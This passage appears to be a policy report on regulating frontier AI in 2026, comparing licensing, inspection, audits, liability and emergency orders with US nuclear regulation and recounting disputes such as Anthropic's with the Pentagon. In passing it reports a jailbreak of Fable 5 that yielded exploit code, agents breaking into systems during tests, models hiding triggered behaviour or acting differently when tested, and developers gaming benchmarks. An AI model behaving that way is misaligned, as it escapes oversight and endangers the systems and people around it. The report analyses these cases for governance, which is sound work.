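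Better security is the strongest reason for a state project. A government can keep model weights on isolated networks, vet everyone with access and use its intelligence services against spies, though Soviet agents infiltrated Los Alamos despite vetting and counterintelligence. It could also require private companies to take much the same precautions, as it does with weapons contractors. Security is therefore a clearer argument for strict standards than for state ownership.

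Supporters also argue that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The 1946 Act required the Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", and no AI company has to tell legislators as much. But secrecy can undo that advantage. In 1947 a Commission official instructed staff to classify any document about radiation experiments on people that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A secret AI project could hide its failures in the same way, and outside testers such as METR might never get access.

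Tom Davidson and colleagues, also at Forethought, warned in 2025 that advanced AI could help a small group seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials whom leaders have always needed and who might refuse orders. A single state project would put that AI under one chain of command. Private ownership is only a partial safeguard, since a company's leaders could also try to seize power, but several developers with different owners are harder to take over than one.

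A state project might also lose many of its best researchers, because security clearances normally require citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. The Manhattan Project employed foreigners such as Enrico Fermi, but most of them had fled the enemy, which made the exception easier. The Chinese government would probably see an American state project as a bid for dominance and speed up its own work.

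### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US military was already using Anthropic's model Claude when the two sides disagreed over who should set limits on its use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025, the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude too unreliable.

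On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the department made the designation under two laws. Lawfare had found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law.

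| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| Does the risk require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

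Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The department had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, told Anthropic in an email about a new contract that "we are very close here".

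The D.C. Circuit judges applied the other law and considered a narrower question. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

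*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) objects that the court relied on what Anthropic could in theory do through updates, and on refusals the company had since fixed. The military also tests each new version before using it. Testing isn't a complete answer, because Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can hide a trained behaviour until a particular trigger appears. But that limitation applies to any company's model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude itself was no riskier than others.

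Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the government, arguing that the San Francisco decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to forbid other companies to trade with the supplier. Judge Lin agreed that the department could buy elsewhere, and her order leaves it free to end its contracts with Anthropic. Neither law, however, gave Hegseth the power to cut off all business with the company, as he had announced he would.

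Most of the pressure came from that wider ban. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated, and the government didn't dispute, that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The narrower designation that survives keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but doesn't bar it from the rest of the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that officials could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military requirements.

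The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are broader than the two in the court record.

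Procurement pressure changed who supplied the military, but Anthropic kept its two restrictions. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, and that public use of Claude surged after the dispute. Hegseth's standard terms for AI contracts require fewer limits on use and do not slow training. Anthropic continued building frontier models throughout, as can any company that is able to survive without government contracts.

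## Licences and government approval before release

Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and go on training models, but a company that needs a licence can't refuse the regulator's terms and carry on with the licensed activity. People often also use "approval" for several milder rules. The rules differ in who has to prove what before work goes ahead, and in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

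| Rule | What the developer does first | Who has to prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Gives its name and basic details | Nobody has to prove anything about safety | Work goes ahead |
| Notification | Reports a planned training run or release, sometimes a set time in advance | The regulator needs grounds to intervene | Work goes ahead, perhaps after a wait |
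| Licensing | Submits evidence of safety | The developer has to show that the work is safe enough | Work can't start |
| Power to stop a product | Nothing | The regulator has to show that the product is dangerous or unlawful | The product stays on sale |

The last column matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Under a notification rule, developers can release models that an overworked agency has not had time to review, whereas under a licensing rule they must wait. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests that falls between the two. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the rule would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every new frontier model.

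### A reactor's path through the NRC

An American company that wants to build and run a power reactor goes through roughly these steps:

1. Application. The company describes the site, the design, its finances and its staff. NRC officials first check that the application is complete enough to review, which takes about two months.
2. Safety analysis. In a report that can run to thousands of pages, the company works through possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of outside power, and shows how the plant would contain the radioactive material.
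3. Review. NRC engineers question the company, repeat some of its calculations and write a safety evaluation. A committee of independent experts gives its own opinion, and other staff study the environmental effects.
4. Hearing. The NRC holds a hearing before it allows construction. People who live nearby can contest the application if they raise a specific objection and support it.
5. Construction. Inspectors compare the work with the approved design.
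6. Operation. The company has to show that the finished plant meets the licence conditions before it loads fuel. The first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can order a shutdown at any time.

Companies can apply for one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another to operate it, or for a combined licence, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced in 1989. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for combined licences for two new reactors in March 2008 and got them in February 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

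Applicants pay for the NRC's time, at about $320 an hour in 2025, so a 100,000-hour review would cost about $32 million. Preparing an application can cost far more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work to get its first design approved. That approval didn't include permission to build a reactor.

Congress tried to speed up reactor licensing with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act more than halved the hourly fee for applicants with advanced designs and set a 25-month target for deciding on some reactors that copy an approved design at an existing nuclear site. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to rewrite its rules by November 2026. If the NRC misses the 18-month deadline it can lose fee income, but the reactor doesn't get a licence automatically, so the company still has to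 show that it is safe. The NRC can move faster than it used to. In December 2025 its staff finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally scheduled.

### Training, internal use or release

A regulator asked to license a training run would not yet have a model to test. It could instead check the company's security, its plans for testing the model during training, and what happened with its previous model. Similarly, the NRC can grant a construction permit for a reactor based on a preliminary design and examine the final design later.

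A licence for internal use would cover unreleased models like the one behind the July break-in. But developers change their models and tools all the time, and a regulator couldn't approve each new version. It could instead license the company's procedures and test environments. The NRC does something like this with operating reactors. Its rules let an operator change a plant without prior approval if the change raises the risk of an accident minimally at most.

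Release is the easiest stage to license, because testers can examine a finished model together with its safeguards. It is also the last chance to stop open weights from spreading. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Sanders and Casar bills would require approval of development plans as well.

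### What would replace the safety analysis

Reactor engineers estimate the frequency of a rare accident from the frequencies of more ordinary failures:

frequency of core damage = frequency of the first fault × chance that all the safety systems then fail

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in every 10,000 times, and the core suffers damage from this cause once in 10 million years. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood or a maintenance error disables both pumps together, the damage happens about once in 900,000 years, or 11 times as often. The NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes is once in 10,000 years for each reactor.

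These estimates can be badly wrong, as at Fukushima in 2011, where one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators. But they rest on decades of records about pumps and valves, and on well-understood physics. AI developers have no comparable records of parts, because engineers can't divide a model into components with known failure rates. They have to test the whole thing. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be about 95 per cent confident that

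failure rate < 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in about 3,300. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. A model that failed once in a million tasks would fail about 100 times a day if it handled 100 million tasks daily.

Even this formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers look for unusual requests that the testers never tried, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found six unauthorised intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate applies to those particular tests, with their particular misconfiguration, and is very weak evidence of how often an agent would break into something while working for a bank. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so a flaw that makes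 one copy fail can also make the copy checking it fail.

A developer could instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require one for nuclear plants, and extended the approach to offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four arguments that an AI developer could make:

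- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The model might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent one.
- The model could cause a catastrophe, but its developers have good evidence that it wouldn't.
- For systems that people can no longer judge themselves, trustworthy AI advisers consider the model safe.

The first argument is the strongest because developers can test it fairly directly, but it gets weaker as AI systems become more capable. Developers then have to rely on the second argument, whose strength depends on how hard the safeguards are to get around.

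A safety case can also give false comfort, since the people who write it usually want the project to continue. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A regulator that accepts safety cases needs staff who can look for flaws in them.

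### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

The US government already examines some models before release, mainly under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

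The order describes all this as voluntary, and one clause rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was good at helping someone build a biological weapon but poor at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI does test for biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements with developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

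Officials had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. CBS News reported in September that officials had finalised the framework in August but had not published it.

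Developers who could see the benchmark could train their models to do well on it or to hide what they can do. That is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but it doesn't explain why the procedure is secret too. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) draws the same distinction. The NRC withholds security details but publishes its rules and most of its safety evaluations, so applicants know what they have to prove and outsiders can see whether it treats companies alike.

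Gold Eagle is a separate programme under the same order, and accounts of it conflict. The White House (2026) presents it as a new model for cyber defence. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a clearinghouse that uses AI to find software flaws and distribute the information needed to fix them. In July, however, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the programme would let the White House decide which companies got access to new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays that report and includes a White House official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

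The order's text supports the narrower description of Gold Eagle. The clause that creates the clearinghouse covers vulnerabilities and patches, and doesn't give the clearinghouse power over access to models. The clause about choosing trusted partners belongs to the voluntary framework. CNBC's sources may still be right about what officials do in practice, because officials had already influenced access without any such power. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers whose names it had shared with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote the company as saying that it did so at the government's request and that this should not become the "long-term default". The model went on general release on 9 July.

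### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to that request, Anthropic had learned that the government could act without a company's agreement. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Anthropic had to argue that these safeguards would hold, because it could not argue that the model was incapable of serious hacking.

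The Commerce Department's directive took effect as soon as it arrived on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

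A report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards triggered the controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

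Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. However, outsiders with the Amazon report could check its most important claim by running the same prompts on older models. If the claim is right, the government took a model away from everyone over an ability the public already had. Officials may have worried that one small gap in the safeguards meant there were larger ones that could expose all of Mythos 5's abilities. That concern would have been reasonable, but they didn't publish it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards only that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

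For those 18 days, Fable 5 was effectively under a licensing rule. The letter ending the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says "a license is no longer required" to export the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig regards the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

Developers can refuse a review under the June order, and no published document penalises them for doing so. But the order's clause against licensing applies only to its own section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including export controls. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If a developer refuses a review, the department can still take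 its model offline the same day.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab has called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". It is worse than licensing in that companies have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. It is also weaker, because a model that officials overlook can go on sale without approval. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. So do five Democratic senators, who warned in August that unpredictable interruptions would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

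### Other ways to divide the burden of proof

The European Union has a published process, and it doesn't require approval before release. Under the AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the law's compute threshold. It must also assess the model's systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages:

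1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code as well as the finished product.
3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or, where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk.
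4. It can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or €1.5 billion for a company with revenue of €50 billion. The developer must do the first safety assessment, and the Commission can stop a sale only after finding a problem. The EU's system is therefore a power to stop products, combined with notification and reporting duties. It suits an office with a few dozen specialists better than licensing would, but relying on developers to do the first assessment also means the office may miss problems.

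American proposals divide the burden differently. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The Frontier Act also puts the burden on the government, which would have to identify an imminent catastrophic risk before it could suspend development.

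Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is part of a debate about placing outsiders inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues that the law should require independent monitors inside these companies to evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency. Some companies have voluntarily promised to admit monitors, but Schiff thinks competition makes such promises hard to keep. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that by October he was dismissing the industry's "self-policing" as insufficient.

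A monitor is not equivalent to a licence, because the company can start work without anyone's approval. The company still decides on the release if the monitor can only inform the public or an agency. But a monitor has much of a licensing officer's power if a release has to wait until the monitor's objection is settled. Monitors also see a model during training and internal use, which a review in the 30 days before release does not cover.

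None of these bills was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the rules' scope and timing uncertain while Trump is president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Did licensing strangle nuclear power?

Opponents of AI licensing often point to American nuclear power, which became so expensive that utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing coal and gas. Building more reactors would probably have prevented many more deaths, so if licensing was to blame for the decline in orders, it did a lot of harm.

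The physicist Bernard Cohen, a committed supporter of nuclear power, made the best-known case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He estimated that increasingly strict rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, on top of inflation. The NRC and its predecessor did keep changing their requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans for years longer.

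Later studies attribute less of the rise in costs to regulation. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs of American nuclear plants by component. They found that soft costs, such as supervising workers, contributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the extra supervisors were presumably there to satisfy inspectors, though, so part of the soft costs may also be due to regulation.

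Every country with nuclear power licenses its reactors, so comparing costs between countries can help show whether licensing itself makes reactors unaffordable. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in several other countries, and fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar plants. Critics objected that the study left out interest, which accounts for much of the cost of delays. Even so, its results fit better with the view that unstable rules and one-off designs make reactors unaffordable than with the view that licensing itself does.

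Other causes had nothing to do with the NRC. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. At Vogtle, where the company had its combined licence before main construction began, the cost still rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Unfinished designs, inexperienced suppliers and the bankruptcy of the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, caused much of the increase.

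The finding about costs applies only partly to AI. An AI developer doesn't have to rebuild physical structures when a rule changes, and one approval can cover every copy of a model. Fees would matter little at the frontier, since a $32 million review like the example above would add about 3 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

Reviews would take up a much larger share of a model's time at the frontier than of a reactor's working life. A review of three and a half years takes up about 6 per cent of a reactor's 60-year life. If a model stays at the frontier for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that period, and even the NRC's new 18-month deadline would last three times as long as the period itself. Licensing at the NRC's speed would therefore amount to a pause, even if it wasn't intended as one. An AI regulator would have to finish most reviews within weeks, which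 it could do only by starting during training. Nuclear history is also a reason to set the standard before an expensive training run begins, so that a developer doesn't learn afterwards that it needed different safeguards.

### Large firms and small ones

A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. If an application costs $20 million, that is 2 per cent of a $1 billion training run but 40 per cent of a $50 million one. Large companies can afford the lawyers, and they tend to have more influence on the standards. The NRC wrote its detailed rules around large water-cooled reactors, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions or argue that particular rules made no sense for their reactors. An AI standard based on the filters today's leading companies use could put a newcomer with a better safety method in the same position.

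The usual response to concerns about what reviews would cost small companies is to license only the largest training runs, because a company that can pay for a frontier run can pay for a review. That spares smaller companies until regulators have to lower the compute threshold. Congress has already tried to reduce costs in nuclear licensing by discounting fees for advanced reactors. An AI regulator could go further and test small developers' models at public expense. If each review cost $1 million, 50 a year would cost $50 million, five times what CAISI gets now.

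## Inspection, audit and limits on pace while research continues

Once licensed, an American power reactor operates under continuing regulation. Government inspectors remain on site, the operator must telephone the regulator about serious faults, and the owners of every other reactor in the country must help pay if there is a large accident. Legislators have proposed similar tools for AI, along with emergency orders and limits on pace, which would let research continue under supervision.

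### Inspectors on site

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at reactors in 1978, and most sites now have at least two. The inspectors have an office at the plant, attend its planning meetings, walk through the control room, watch tests of pumps and valves, and read the operator's list of faults. NRC rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally move to another site within seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. The reactor's owner pays for inspections through fees to the NRC, but can't choose or dismiss the inspector.

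Inspectors can still miss serious damage. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. Resident inspectors had been at the plant throughout the years of corrosion. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down by the end of 2001 to look for cracks in the same area, but the agency let the company wait until February 2002.

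The AI counterpart is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a company with continuing access to its models. Anthropic and some other developers have promised to admit such evaluators, and on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed requiring them and giving them "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed how much such access can reveal. But Anthropic could remove evidence from METR's public report, whereas a reactor owner can't edit the NRC's findings.

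Evaluators also have more to read than reactor inspectors do. Two people can walk around a power station, but an AI company may run thousands of agents at once. Evaluators could easily miss that a company was automating research if it let them test models but not see how its staff used those models.

Who pays evaluators affects how independent they are. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill from October that would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator would still want the company to hire it again. Credit rating agencies had the same problem with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. The NRC's arrangement is better because the company pays but the regulator chooses the inspectors.

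### Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

An auditor visits less often than an inspector and usually compares a company's conduct with a written standard. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, relies heavily on audits. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, explains that large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed organisation for continuing assessments of whether the framework itself was good enough, including for models used only inside the company.

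A company can pass a yearly audit by keeping promises that were too weak. The continuing assessments need a supply of qualified assessors that doesn't exist yet, and Amuse on X fears that a shortage would keep new companies out of the market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits in an earlier House draft put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). That is a good reason to bind auditors to secrecy, as financial auditors are, but it hardly justifies dropping the audits.

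Incident reports let one company learn from another's mistake. The nuclear industry learned this from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the same Ohio plant, and operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they realised their error in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer warned in a memo that this could happen again, but the company didn't pass the warning on to other plants. On 28 March 1979 much the same sequence happened at Three Mile Island with the reactor near full power, and about half of the core melted.

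Nuclear plant operators have to telephone the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour about emergencies, and within four or eight hours about many lesser events. Written reports are due within 60 days, and the NRC publishes most of them.

In December 1979 the industry also created its own peer-review body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), funded by its members. INPO teams, which include engineers from other plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the heads of the other companies hear them and an industry insurer uses them when setting premiums. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the two top executives left the following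 year.

AI companies share one of the reactor owners' motives for peer review, because a bad accident at one company would bring stricter rules for all. But most reactor owners sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing each other their plants. An OpenAI engineer who reviewed Anthropic's work would learn things that OpenAI wants to know, so an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would need its own staff.

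Reporting places little burden on companies, but it fails if they don't notice an incident or the law defines incidents too narrowly. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's law will allow 72 hours. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days after its security team documented the Medicare intrusion. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, however, the state definitions generally require actual harm such as death, injury or property loss, although they include some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Many of the 2026 break-ins might therefore not count. The 1977 fault at Davis-Besse harmed nobody either, but a report of it would have been the most useful one the industry could have had.

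Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has noticed but doesn't want to report. Federal law bars nuclear employers from punishing staff who raise safety concerns, but someone still has to act on those concerns. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, spent years objecting that crews moved hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the rules allowed. NRC officials had known about the practice, but little changed until *Time* magazine put him on its cover in 1996.

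California protects AI whistleblowers, and Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblower protection (Tam, *United States*). Such laws matter most when an employee wants to disclose specific facts covered by a confidentiality agreement, such as a failed safety test. WLRN reported that a researcher who left Anthropic in September wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". That is an opinion, which needs less protection. Employees who disclose facts risk their careers, even if a company that punishes them has to pay compensation.

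### Liability and the Price-Anderson pool

In the 1950s insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and manufacturers refused to build reactors if a larger accident could bankrupt them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this. In the mid-2020s it worked roughly as follows:

1. The owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of private insurance for the site.
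2. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, which they can pay in yearly instalments.
3. Beyond that total the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

With 95 reactors, the total is

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

The same insurance applies whether the operator or a supplier caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. After a very serious accident, they don't have to prove negligence either. Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, and no American accident has required payments from the shared pool. An accident like Fukushima would exhaust the pool. Japan's government has put the total cost of Fukushima, including decommissioning the plant, at over 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

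Five AI developers could match the American pool by promising about $3.3 billion each. Their pool would also give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and insurers would demand evidence before setting a premium. The case for capping their liability is much weaker. Congress limited nuclear companies' liability because they would not build otherwise, but AI companies are already building. A cap would leave victims or taxpayers to pay for the largest accidents, which companies most need a reason to prevent.

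The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the way to enforce a developer's other duties, though someone still has to turn that principle into a workable standard. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that neither liability nor insurance can deal with a catastrophe, because nobody could pay for it afterwards. Most AI accidents so far have been small enough for a court to set damages.

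### Emergency orders

Governments can end a harm already under way by ordering a company to stop, but they have to learn of the harm from someone else. During the stoppage, the company loses revenue and its customers lose the service. The NRC can order an immediate shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom, but the owner can then ask for a hearing.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill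 as written apparently would not have covered it. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could afford to disobey for quite a while, since the maximum penalty is about 15 per cent of its daily revenue.

Governments can also misuse a stop order. Anthropic's October draft would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and would explicitly bar every other agency from doing so. The risk would have to be imminent and involve over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable after the events of June, but a judge needs time, and agents broke into Hugging Face in a weekend. A better rule might let officials act first and require them to defend the order in court within days.

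### The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, followed by a discussion draft. On the same day, Lori Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, which her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined. The comparison below draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It also uses accounts of the July version of FRONTIER where the revision seems to keep its design.

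| | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Licensed independent organisations |
| Standard to meet | Binding standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary; the July version required an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Capability growth | CAISI could require limits | No limits |
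| Automated AI research | CAISI could require human oversight | Disclosure and audits |
| State laws | Stricter ones survive | Stricter ones survive |
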